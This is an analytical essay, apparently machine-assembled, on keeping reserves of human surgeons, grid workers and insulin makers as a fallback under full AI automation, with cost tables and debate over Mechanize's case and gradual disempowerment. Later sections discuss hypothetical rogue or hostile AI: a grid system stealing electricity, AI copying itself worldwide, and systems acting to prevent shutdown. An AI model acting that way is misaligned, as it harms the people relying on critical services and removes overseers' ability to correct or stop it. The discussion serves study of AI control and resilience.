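Reservists could practise on simulators or do some of the real work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should divide tasks among people and other AI systems, suggests occasionally giving people tasks that a machine would otherwise do, to maintain their skills. It accepts that this would make the work slightly less efficient.

*The enrichment paradox*, the mathematical model of skill and dependence, gives a reason to expect large benefits from regular work without AI. In the model, people learn at a rate proportional to

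(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D),

where H is human ability, ε is a small constant and D is dependence on AI. If D is close to 1, the last factor is close to zero, and people learn almost nothing however able they are. When AI is unavailable, they have to do the work themselves and begin learning again.

In the model, with AI capability set at 0.9, human ability settles at 0.127 if the AI is always available. If the AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, equivalent to 13 weeks a year, ability settles at 0.346, just above the model's collapse threshold of 0.3. This is a 2.7-fold improvement, but under other assumptions the improvement ranges from 1.2-fold to 11-fold, so the model is of little use for deciding how many weeks of practice a government should require.

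Real work carries risks that drills avoid. If robots operate better than people, every patient who goes to a human surgeon so that the surgeon can practise accepts a higher risk. The reserve could ask for volunteers, choose operations in which the robot's advantage is small, and have a robot ready to take over. But a surgeon who knows that a robot can take over gets no practice at operating without that backup.

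### Tools and command

Human experts in a reserve would need supplies as well as skills. A surgeon needs anaesthetics, sterile instruments, light and blood, and under full automation machines would supply all of them. If she practised with those supplies, she would show only that she can operate while the rest of the economy is running. A more demanding exercise would use only supplies that the reserve had stored or made itself.

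Letting reservists use AI would make each of them more productive and might help them understand machines that have surpassed human experts. But if their AI ran on the same software as the hospital's robots, one fault could disable both. The reserve could keep an older AI system on computers with no outside connection, though its members would still need to practise without it in case it shared a flaw with the newer systems.

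Someone also has to decide when the reserve takes over. *The Wandering Must Continue* proposes that governments fund its mathematical offices without any money from AI companies, since the offices would examine machine reasoning on the public's behalf. The same argument applies to reservists who might have to switch off a company's product. But a government that controlled the only people able to run the grid by hand would have power over everyone who used it. Splitting the reserve among regions and professions would limit that power, though it would also slow a national response.

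Whoever is in command must be able to reach the reservists. If machines run the telephone network, pay the salaries and keep the list of names, a failure could leave thousands of capable people at home waiting for instructions. Reservists would need standing orders on where to go if communications failed, and the authority to begin work when they got there.

### Training newcomers

A reserve of only today's experts would disappear within a few decades. To maintain 4,000 surgeons with 30-year careers, a reserve must replace about 133 of them every year. If training takes ten years, it will have about 1,330 trainees at any time, or one for every three practising surgeons.

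The trainees would also have to learn without relying on AI. Brookings compares AI to pocket calculators, which schools introduced only after pupils had learned arithmetic by hand and could recognise a wrong answer. It recommends that universities and licensing boards test students without AI before they qualify, and that firms set aside AI-free periods during apprenticeships. According to *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), the energy company Shell already has a milder rule, which requires early-career staff to frame a problem themselves before using AI.

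AI could still do some of the teaching. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a system that gives junior staff tasks suited to their level, helps them with templates and partial solutions, and withdraws that help as they improve. The paper presents this as better than having trainees watch machines work. Under full automation, a reserve could use such a system to train surgeons when few human teachers remained, as long as some of them could still judge whether it was teaching the right things.

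Recruits would also need a reason to stay. *Managing the Human Fallback* studies firms that keep human skill in reserve for when AI falls short, and notes that workers who can change jobs have reason to leave those that build little skill. Reservists in a fully automated economy would have no better job to take, but they could stop working altogether. Years of repetitive drills would probably drive out the ambitious ones first, which is another argument for giving reservists real patients.

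### What a reserve would cost

Insurance arithmetic gives a simple test. A reserve pays for itself on average if

C < p × L,

where C is its yearly cost, p is the yearly chance of a failure in which the country would need it, and L is the loss the reserve would prevent in that failure. L does not include losses that would happen anyway. Dividing C by L gives the break-even chance, the yearly probability above which the reserve is worth buying.

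This example uses assumed figures throughout. A hypothetical country of ten million people has a yearly output of $600 billion. It keeps 4,000 doctors in reserve, each of whom requires $150,000 a year in pay and another $150,000 for trainees, equipment and premises. The total is $1.2 billion a year, or 0.2% of output. If the doctors would save 20,000 lives in a major failure, and the government values each life at $5 million, the reserve would prevent a loss of $100 billion. It would therefore be worth its cost if the chance of such a failure were above 1.2% a year, or about once in 83 years.

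The result depends heavily on how many lives the doctors could save:

| Lives saved in a failure | Prevented loss | Break-even chance per year | Equivalent frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $10 billion | 12% | Once in 8 years |
| 20,000 | $100 billion | 1.2% | Once in 83 years |
| 200,000 | $1 trillion | 0.12% | Once in 833 years |

If the hospitals had no electricity or drugs, the doctors might save only the 2,000. The country could get more for its money by first keeping a reserve of grid workers and insulin makers. Suppose it kept 1,000 of them at the same cost per person as the doctors and spent another $200 million a year on their factory and spare parts, for a total of $500 million a year. If these workers kept all 50,000 insulin users alive, they would prevent a loss of $250 billion. The reserve would then break even if the chance of needing it were 0.2% a year, or once in 500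 years. It would also make the doctors more useful by keeping the hospitals supplied.

Practising on real patients adds to the cost. If each of the 4,000 doctors treated 100 patients a year who would otherwise have gone to a machine, and one in 10,000 of those patients died as a result, the reserve would cause 40 deaths a year. Valuing each death at $5 million would raise the reserve's yearly cost to $1.4 billion and the doctors' break-even chance to 1.4%.

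A reserve may also fail when the country calls on it. If exercises showed that it would save only half as many lives as planned, the break-even chance would double. A fallback that *The AI Resilience Gap* would call "fictional" prevents no loss, so any money spent on it is wasted.

Full automation could make the country much richer. Gates, defending a tax on AI and robots, expects that "we'll be able to afford a little inefficiency" in return for keeping people employed. Whether a reserve would become a smaller burden depends on what happens to its costs. Suppose output grows tenfold, to $6 trillion a year, and the government also values each life ten times as highly, so that saving 20,000 lives is worth $1 trillion:

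| What happens to the doctors' costs | Yearly cost | Share of output | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and other costs stay the same | $1.2 billion | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| Only pay rises tenfold | $6.6 billion | 0.11% | 0.66% |
| Pay and other costs rise tenfold | $12 billion | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Experts' pay would probably rise if everyone shared in the new wealth. Someone with a comfortable income from the machines' output would want a lot of money to spend ten years learning surgery and thirty more practising it, although some people would do it for interest or prestige. If the wealth went mostly to the machines' owners, people would join the reserve for less money, but the owners might be less willing to fund it. In either case, equipment and training could become cheaper, because machines would make the simulators and do much of the teaching.

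The test leaves out the reserve's value as a deterrent, since it counts only failures in which the reservists go to work. It also treats a rare, large loss as equal to frequent small ones that average the same amount. Homeowners pay insurance premiums higher than their average losses because they could not bear the worst one, and a country might reasonably spend more on a reserve than the average loss it would prevent.

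The yearly chance of failure is the hardest number to estimate, because no fully automated economy exists in which to count failures. Even a country that was confident in its estimate would know only that a reserve was better than doing nothing. The same $1.2 billion a year could instead buy a larger insulin stock or a second set of machines from a different manufacturer, and either might save more lives.

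## The case for full automation without a human backup

Some of the people who favour full automation are trying to build it. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, a company that sells automation, argued in two essays from October 2025 that full automation is inevitable and that people should welcome it. Both essays end by inviting software engineers to apply to Mechanize, so the writers have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neither essay discusses what would happen if machines failed or people lost the skills to do without them. The best answers to the dependence argument come from other writers.

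### Why Mechanize considers full automation inevitable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that society has no real choice between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. For example, a company can give a cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm, but every room still needs a person in it. If a robot can clean a whole room unaided, the company can build a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms with no workers. They expect AI to assist people only while its abilities are limited. After that, AI that fully replaces workers would outcompete AI that assists them in virtually every job.

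The essay supports this with examples from the history of technology. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and his co-authors infer that inventions appear soon after they become possible, whoever makes them. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it.

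Societies have sometimes held technologies back. The essay argues that the United States could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants do much the same job, whereas many countries built nuclear weapons, which have no close substitute. It concedes that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but notes that a country would wait decades for any advantage from it. It concludes that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but cannot forgo it.

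Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Mechanize that competition pushes companies to replace people, but they see this as a danger, while Mechanize sees it as a reason to automate quickly. If both are right about competition, a ban on full automation would fail. A reserve of human experts then looks more useful, because a country can keep one without giving up any machines.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, rejects the claim of inevitability. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told a Harvard audience that the AI industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force behind society. He said people hold this view because it feels inevitable, not because they think it is good. The historical examples are stronger evidence than a feeling, but they mostly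 show that somebody will invent a useful technology. They are much weaker evidence about what else a society will choose to keep once it has that technology.

### Living on the work of machines

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation will make wages collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to survive, while living standards rise sharply. People would live on investments, rent and government payments. They compare this with the end of child labour. Farm children as young as five once worked because their families could not afford to let them play. Machines made families richer, parents stopped sending children to work, and governments later outlawed the practice. They expect people to look back on adult work in a similar way.

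Its main comparison is with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and only citizens can receive most welfare benefits, including minimum pensions worth more than $5,700 a month and retirement from the age of 50. After full automation, all of humanity would be in the position of Qatari citizens, with thousands of robots per person replacing the migrants. The essay calls a tenfold increase in output "very conservative". By its calculation, if US tax revenue grew in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay the average adult more than $150,000 a year.

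Barnett and his co-authors concede that people who own almost nothing when full automation arrives might live badly or even starve. They think this risk is small in rich democracies, where social spending has grown from less than 10% of output in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35%. They also argue that the rich have too little political power to stop redistribution, or they would have abolished progressive income tax long ago.

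Qatar shows that people can live well on work they do not do, but also that they come to rely on the workers. If every migrant left Qatar tomorrow, the country would be in serious trouble, but it could recruit cooks, builders and nurses from abroad, and its citizens could learn from them. This would not be possible if the machines stopped after full automation, because no other country would have a human workforce to send.

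Retirement is a gentler comparison than Qatar. *Retiring Humans*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a talk to about 70 retired people, who readily saw the analogy with a whole species retiring. Many of them thought only empathy stops younger people from taking their property. According to the post, there are also economic reasons to respect property rights. If machines had the same reasons, people could live on their savings without knowing how to do the machines' work. But young workers also protect pensioners' property because they hope to retire themselves, and machines might have no such interest. Property rights also don't help in a breakdown. A diabetic who owns shares in an insulin factory will still die if the factory stops and nobody can restart it.

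### Everyone already depends on strangers

People already depend on specialists and machines they do not understand, and most live comfortably with it. The musician Brian Eno described such a life in 2015, in answer to a question from the website Edge. On a morning at his cottage he turns on the central heating, eats porridge and plans a trip into town by bus. He does not know how the oil reached his house or how the burner works, and he could not mend the bus, but none of this troubles him. He thinks of civilisation as a vast supercomputer that solves his problems in ways he does not understand, and of digital AI as "just the latest step".

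In his Atlantic essay *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives the classic example of a pencil, which nobody can make alone because it takes foresters, saw millers, miners, chemists and lacquerers. Even the mathematician Andrew Wiles relied on results he had not reproduced himself when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem. If people have depended on others' expertise for centuries, critics of full automation need to explain why depending on a machine is worse than depending on a chemist.

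Eno's own account partly explains this. His supercomputer consists largely of human minds, and he writes that "they're still working at it now". He cannot repair the burner, but a heating engineer in the next town can. Under full automation, the engineer would be as ignorant as Eno. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described a similar future as one of his three "scary" scenarios. According to The Washington Times (2025), he worries that people will have to rely on AI systems whose actions they don't really understand, and that society could then drift in a strange direction without anyone meaning harm.

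*Young man, in mathematics you don't understand things* (2026), a blog post about trusting AI, observes that a human expert who makes a mistake bears some of the consequences in reputation, career and conscience. An AI system does not, and the person who used it remains responsible. This difference may shrink. The post points out that nobody would fire a web developer over a bug in a compiler that somebody else wrote, and people may come to see AI errors the same way. Courts could also make manufacturers pay for their machines' mistakes, which would give manufacturers a reason to be careful.

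Specialists also depend on one another. A surgeon needs farmers, electricians and other people's taxes, so she has little to gain if society stops working. A fully automated economy would not need people in that way. A thousand robots running the same program might also all become incompetent at once, which is unlikely to happen to a country's surgeons because they trained in different places and make different mistakes.

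Machines are in some ways easier to depend on than people. Surgeons get tired, go on strike, retire and sometimes lie about their results. A patient who needs an operation at three in the morning may reasonably prefer a machine that doesn't tire and has a better record. The division of labour shows that people can safely rely on work they do not understand, provided someone else can still do it or the machines are very unlikely to stop. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in the same Edge collection as Eno, doubted that machines were that reliable. He warned that people could become helpless if the machines they think with ever shut down, and thought that an internet crash could already cause enough panic to destroy society within days.

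### Skills that nobody misses

Hardly anyone today could weave the cloth for a shirt by hand, and few people mind. Appiah thinks most deskilling is harmless in the long run. Telegraph operators lost their fluency in Morse code when the telegraph lines disappeared, but they no longer needed it. Other lost skills were drudgery, such as scrubbing laundry by hand.

Losing a skill can let more people do a job. Appiah recounts a study of a Boston bakery where, in the 1970s, Greek men judged the bread by eye and nose, burned their arms on the ovens and strained their backs. By the 1990s, a more varied group of men and women ran the bakery from computer screens. They earned less and did not think of themselves as real bakers, but the bread was still good.

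According to Appiah, pooled data from 24,000 patients showed that AI assistance raised detection of growths during colonoscopies by roughly 20%. He argues that doctors who refused the help out of pride would be irresponsible, even if using it made them slightly worse at working alone. Someone who favours full automation could extend this reasoning to every medical skill. If machines save more patients each year than doctors did, society could lose its doctors and still be better off, unless a failure of the machines killed more people than they had saved.

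Appiah does not extend it that far. He distinguishes harmless losses from the loss of abilities that people seldom need but must have when something goes wrong. He writes that these abilities often "just need to exist somewhere in the system". His example is the US Naval Academy, which brought back basic navigation by the stars because an enemy might jam satellite signals. Most sailors will never need a sextant, but a few who can use one might be enough to guide a fleet. His argument supports letting most people forget most skills while a small number keep the critical ones, which is close to the case for an expert reserve.

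### Machines as the backup for machines

A truly general AI would have the skills to deal with a crisis. Under full automation, machines would already be the best electricians, surgeons and repair engineers, so if a power grid failed, they would probably find the fault long before a retired engineer could. A reserve of less skilled human experts would therefore seem to add nothing.

Spare machines would also avoid most of the problems of Bainbridge's rusty operator. A stored surgical program does not get worse with disuse, and a country can run as many copies as it has hardware for. The country in the earlier example had an eight-week stock of insulin and a human crew that could deliver more in six. If it instead built a sealed factory with its own generators and another manufacturer's robots, and the factory could deliver insulin within a week, the country would have seven weeks to spare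 rather than two. It would also not have to train a crew or keep them interested in a job that might never be needed.

Existing advice on resilience includes many such backups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists systems that isolate infected parts of a network while backup infrastructure keeps critical operations going, and offline copies of software that engineers can use to rebuild after an attack. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that societies prepare independent backups, alternative communications and replacement capacity before a crisis.

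All of this depends on the backups being independent. An AI system that can repair a power grid is useless if the fault that shut down the grid has also shut down the AI, and many backups have failed along with the systems they were protecting. A sealed factory would also need regular trial runs, since its pipes could corrode and its software could fall out of date while it was idle.

A human backup fails for different reasons than an automated one. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on robots and other physical AI systems in critical infrastructure, argues that neither people nor AI is enough alone in an unexpected crisis. AI may fail when events fall outside its models' assumptions, while stress, bias and too much information impair human judgement. It would allow full automation for low-risk or urgent tasks and put people in command when routine procedures no longer fit. The safety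 report likewise includes both backup infrastructure and designs that keep people involved in case AI fails. A country that could afford both a sealed factory and a human crew would be protected against more kinds of failure than one with two sealed factories.

Spare AI systems help least if the danger is that AI is hostile. The energy minister whose grid system was stealing electricity could replace it with another AI system, but without people who understand grids, she would have to trust the replacement because she could not check it. The purpose of the human reserve in *Position* is to keep people in control of critical systems, and a second AI system would not do that, however good it was at repairs.

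### The cost of delay

People die while they wait for better medicine, so anything that slows progress leads to more deaths. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, estimates that if AI were delayed by ten years, nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die of disease and ageing. He would still consider a one-year delay clearly worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but he would not accept a ten-year delay to reduce it by one point.

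The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. That comes to about 620 million over a decade, so Barnett's figure looks high, but either number is enormous. Bostrom compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it succeeded and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Where x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy if

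(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%. The model counts only the interests of people alive today, and Bostrom leaves future generations for another analysis.

These arguments are about delaying AI, and a reserve need not delay it. But a reserve does use money and talent that could have gone into research. As a rough example, suppose every country spent 0.2% of its output on a reserve, the share that 4,000 doctors would cost the imaginary country of ten million people. If this slowed medical research by the same 0.2%, a treatment that ended all deaths and would otherwise have arrived in ten years would arrive about a week later. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.2 million people would die in that week, including about 1,500 in the imaginary country.

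These assumptions are deliberately harsh on the reserve. No treatment will end all deaths, and under full automation machines would do the research, so employing 4,000 people as doctors would not take any scientists away from it. Even under these assumptions, if the doctors could save 20,000 lives in a major failure, the reserve would on average save more lives than it lost as long as the chance of such a failure over the ten years was above 7.5%. The harm from delay is a much stronger argument against rules that restrict the use of the machines themselves, such as requiring every hospital to prove that its staff can manage without AI before using any.

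Barnett also thinks delay does little for safety. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This is a fair account of those technologies, but human engineers and doctors did the fixing, and travellers had alternatives such as trains in the meantime. In a comment on the essay, titotal noted that people also find it harder to adapt when change is very fast. Barnett accepts that general-purpose AI agents are risky for the same reason they are useful, so he does not expect anyone to remove the danger and keep all the benefits.

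Bostrom's conclusion allows more time to prepare. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, although he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A country could use the pause to test its backups and recruit experts while they still had recent experience.

### The November 2026 dispute

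In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills 2026, Axios) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang of Meta objected to any "handover" of society, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro 2026, Newsweek). Axios stood by its report.

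Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but his view on automating tasks is mixed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that more autonomy for AI "will save a lot of lives" in many cases, though he would consider slowing or stopping some deployments to limit job disruption. Surgery is one such task, so a country could have humans make every political decision and still end up with no humans able to perform surgery.

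## The view that a reserve would be too little

Some writers doubt that people would keep making political decisions once machines did all the work. In their view, governments and companies treat people well largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. Full automation would end that need even if no machine ever failed or turned hostile, and a reserve of a few thousand practising surgeons would not restore it.

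### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), the best-known statement of this view, argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on human labour and consent. People also use this dependence deliberately when they strike, boycott companies or refuse to work in industries they dislike. A company with a harmful product may struggle to recruit good engineers, so it has to pay them more or change the product. If it can use competent AI workers instead, it doesn't have to do either. Strikes become less effective for the same reason, and boycotts weaken as people have less money to withhold.

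*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which total labour income near full automation is proportional to the remaining margin for human labour multiplied by a term for how productive the surrounding economy is. How fast labour income would fall therefore depends on how quickly the margin shrinks and how quickly the productivity term grows. If the margin halved every year while the productivity term grew by 50%, labour income would fall by a quarter a year, however rich the economy became.

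States also depend on people, both for taxes and as officials, police officers and soldiers, any of whom can refuse an order. A government that tells its soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will join the crowd instead, a worry it would not have with robots. Citizens would still have votes after full automation, but a government that ignored an election would no longer risk a general strike or a mutiny.

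*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people inside an institution could lose power to machines without anyone planning it. Managers cut human deliberation because it looks slow and expensive beside a machine's. People who no longer deliberate lose the ability, and eventually they cannot contest what the machines decide. The skills lost in this account are those of judges, auditors and civil servants, which a reserve of doctors and engineers would not preserve.

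Sienicki and Sienicki agree that people might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over civilisation's direction. But they do not think dependence necessarily leads to that loss, and they want more evidence than a rise in automation before calling it an existential risk.

Redistribution is one answer to the economic part of the worry. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, notes that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, so a government could direct them to people who lose their jobs. It says other kinds of disempowerment will require political safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution shifts the burden to the state. People who had lost their economic power would need political power to keep the payments coming, but the state would also need them less.

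### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, compares AI to oil. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One reason is that a government living on oil gains little revenue by educating its people. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies living on AI to have even less incentive to educate people, because oil states still need people to manage the income and staff the army, and they know the oil will run out.

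The evidence from oil states is mixed. In a comparison quoted in the essays, the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog looked at Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had lived under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

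Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear revolt, and Drago and Laine accept that this explanation fits most of the Gulf monarchies. If it fits Qatar, which Mechanize offers as a model for life after work, then Qatari pensions depend partly on the rulers' fear of their citizens. Drago and Laine do not expect that fear to last. A regime can return to repression once the danger of revolt has passed, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones might leave it with little to fear.

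Norway did better by another route. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and the country already had a stable democracy and an honest bureaucracy when it found the oil. Its example is encouraging for countries that have those institutions today, but it is a weak test of the theory, because oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue and most Norwegians still do work that someone needs. No state has yet been able to do without its people altogether, so applying the comparison to full automation is an extrapolation. Drago and Laine concede that culture and institutions change slowly, but they think incentives shape societies more in the long run.

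### Two kinds of leverage

Critch and Krueger (2020) make an earlier version of the argument in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research that might reduce the risk of human extinction. They list economic displacement as a hazard because people with nothing to sell lose "trade leverage", the ability to get what they need by offering something in return.

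*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) puts this into a bargaining model with an AI that does not care about people. People have leverage over it from two sources: what they contribute, and the cost they can impose if bargaining fails. If n is the first, γ the second and x the share of output that people need to be no worse off than before AI, the AI will leave them that well off only if

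n + γ > x.

Even then, a strong enough bargainer may give people less. When the AI no longer needs people, n falls to zero and the outcome depends entirely on γ. The paper does not count that as a mutually beneficial relationship, because the AI would do better if people were gone.

Economists might object that n never reaches zero. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. Employing people could likewise remain worthwhile for as long as machine time was scarce. But Barnett and his co-authors at Mechanize themselves expect that wages could fall below what people need to live on.

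Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about a hostile machine, arguing that a greedy superintelligence would often refrain from taking everything. If people could flee to a rival machine, competition would restrain it. If they were trapped with a single machine, it would have a stake in their future output and would tax them without ruining them, as a sensible autocrat does. A machine with no long-term stake would still have to keep its bargains to get goods that people had not yet produced. People fare worse in each case than in the one before, but they survive in all three.

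All three mechanisms depend on people producing something useful to the machine. They may well describe a partly automated economy. Under full automation, a machine could get the same goods more cheaply from other machines, so a threat to withhold human output would have very little effect.

### Why an idle reserve gives people little leverage

Before automation, a strike by the doctors in the imaginary country of ten million people would have forced out the health minister within weeks. If its 4,000 reserve doctors went on strike, the machines would go on treating patients, and most of the public would learn of the strike only from the news. The reserve doctors would have little bargaining power because nobody needs their work until the machines stop. Treating real patients would keep them skilled, but robots could take over all those patients the next day.

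The leverage a reserve provides would belong to very few people. Drago and Laine recount how bronze weapons, effective but scarce, let a small class of chariot-riding warriors dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power spread out again. A reserve is more like bronze, since its 4,000 doctors and 1,000 grid workers and insulin makers would be only one person in 2,000. Anyone else who wanted something from the government would have to hope that those 5,000 people, or whoever commanded them, took their side.

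Funding is a further difficulty. Machines or their owners would produce the country's entire income, so the reserve would be funded by taxes on the companies whose products it might have to switch off. A government that had come to rely on those companies could get rid of the reserve without announcing a closure, simply by ending recruitment. If it did, half the surgeons would be gone in 15 years.

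These objections count against relying on a reserve to make a government or a company answer to the public, but not against keeping one as protection from breakdowns.

### The reserve against a limited fault

How much a reserve could do about dangerous machines depends on how many other machines people can still rely on. The easiest case is a fault confined to one system. Suppose a bad update makes the surgical robots in one region cut too deep, while the power, the drug supply and the telephones work normally. Doctors in the reserve could take over the urgent operations that week. Engineers could isolate the robots, restore an older version of the software and watch the first few operations. But working machines from another region could probably do all this faster. The experts would be most useful for deciding whether the repaired robots were safe, since the government might not want to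 leave that decision to a machine of the same make.

### A hostile system that people can still disconnect

The energy minister whose grid system steals electricity is in a harder position. If she uses her switch, engineers have to confirm that the system is off, restart the grid by hand and balance supply and demand without the usual software. Doctors have to keep people alive through the outage, starting with those on ventilators and dialysis, and they need drugs that don't come from the system's allies. Her reserve could do all of this if it had its own supplies and the other machines stayed neutral.

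A system that has copied itself around the world is harder to disconnect. In a study for the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three things the United States might do alone and at short notice. It could detonate nuclear warheads in space to disable electronics on the ground, shut down the internet, or release other AI programs to hunt the rogue one or starve it of computing resources. He concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

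The first two options would also do enormous harm. Industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and armed forces all use the internet. Vermeer expects that shutting it down without preparation would cause "massive economic harm" and significantly harm people's well-being, though he does not put a figure on it. The nuclear option could cripple the power, computing and communications that people would need to keep fighting, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike. He writes that people would have to be sure the response would not do more harm than the threat.

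Vermeer was writing about infrastructure that still had human staff. The rogue AI he had in mind was highly integrated with key systems, could survive without human maintainers and had goals that threatened people on a large scale. Full automation would create the first two conditions by itself, and it would also remove the workers who might have kept some services going by hand.

A reserve could replace some of them. Shutting down the internet would at best contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove it while coordinating without the internet, which could take months. Crews who could run power stations, waterworks and hospitals offline for that long would save many lives, and having them might make it possible to consider a shutdown. Vermeer himself concludes that planning and coordination before a crisis could create better options, including local and national responses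 that do less damage than a global one.

Officials reached a similar view in a RAND exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many thought that if a rogue AI really was responsible, it had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They prioritized making critical infrastructure more resilient beforehand, along with fast technical analysis and a detailed response plan.

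The participants also wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A country with a reserve would also need to know the cause of a failure to choose the right response. Its leaders might send engineers to repair what looked like a limited fault and learn too late that the system was hostile. Or they might shut down half the economy when the cause was only a bad update.

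### A system stronger than any human response

Critch and Krueger use the word "prepotent" for AI whose deployment would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humanity could not stop. They say "just turn it off when it's malfunctioning" may fail for advanced AI, either because the system is so embedded in vital services such as food distribution that no government would dare turn it off, or because it acts to prevent people from doing so. Human experts can help with the first problem but not the second.

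Against such a system, doctors could treat the injured while their supplies lasted, and engineers could keep a well or a small generator running. These skills might matter a great deal if the system were indifferent to people and merely stopped supplying them. Scattered communities that had them could survive where others starved, like the exiles on the surface in Forster's story. If the system were trying to kill or control people, it could start with the reserve's factories and stores and the people on its membership list.

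Nothing else people could do after the event would work either, so it is unfair to blame only the reserve for this. Vermeer reaches the same conclusion about his technical options and says the lack of good ones makes prevention more important.

### What this camp would do instead

The most direct remedy is to limit how far machines may replace people. Governments could require human decision-makers in important roles, keep AI out of some areas, or stop AI systems from owning property. Kulveit and colleagues discuss such limits but regard them as stopgaps. A country that kept them would be at a disadvantage against rivals that did not, and Mechanize calls full automation inevitable because of this pressure.

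A legal limit on automation would also give workers less leverage than they had before automation. If the law reserved nursing for people, as Gates's proposal might, a nurses' strike would cause serious disruption, but the government could end it by repealing the law and bringing in robots the same week. Before automation, no parliament could create a replacement workforce by changing the law.

Drago and Laine would rather change which technologies get built. They want AI that makes workers more productive and, later, AI aligned to individual users, so that ordinary people still have something to offer. They would also strengthen democratic institutions and fund defences against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI, partly to remove the excuse for emergency powers. But tools for workers help only while employers want workers, and if Barnett and his co-authors are right, employers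 will eventually stop wanting them. Giving powerful AI to everyone also gives it to criminals, so Drago and Laine put the defences first.

Alternatively, people could keep authority over computing power, the chips and data centres that AI runs on. Machines could then do all the work, while a human institution decided which of them could run. People would keep their leverage without anyone having to do a pointless job. Drago and Laine object strongly to putting this authority in one place. Whoever held it would control technological progress and, once AI had replaced labour, the means of production. Judging from history, Drago and Laine doubt that the holders would ever hand it back. They also quote an admission by PauseAI, a campaign group that favours international control of AI training, that centralisation could create "a single point of failure". Splitting the authority among several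 countries or institutions would reduce that danger but make decisions slower.

Any such body would also face the same problem as the energy minister, because the data centres it might want to close would be running the systems that keep insulin cold.

### How a reserve makes the threat to disconnect credible

Defenders of a reserve can accept most of this criticism. The reserve in *Position* is meant to keep people in power, and it can do that without producing anything, because it makes disconnecting the machines less harmful. In the bargaining model, people can count on getting at least what they would have if bargaining broke down, and a reserve raises that amount.

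The minister's case shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the country's electricity is worth $20 billion a year, so the stolen 5% is worth $1 billion, that annual output falls from $600 billion to half that rate while the grid is down, and that the government values each life at $5 million. The reserve of grid workers and insulin makers restores power in ten days and keeps all but 500 of the 50,000 insulin users alive.

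| Cost of disconnecting | Without a reserve | With a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Time without grid power | 2 years | 10 days |
| Lost output | $600 billion | $8 billion |
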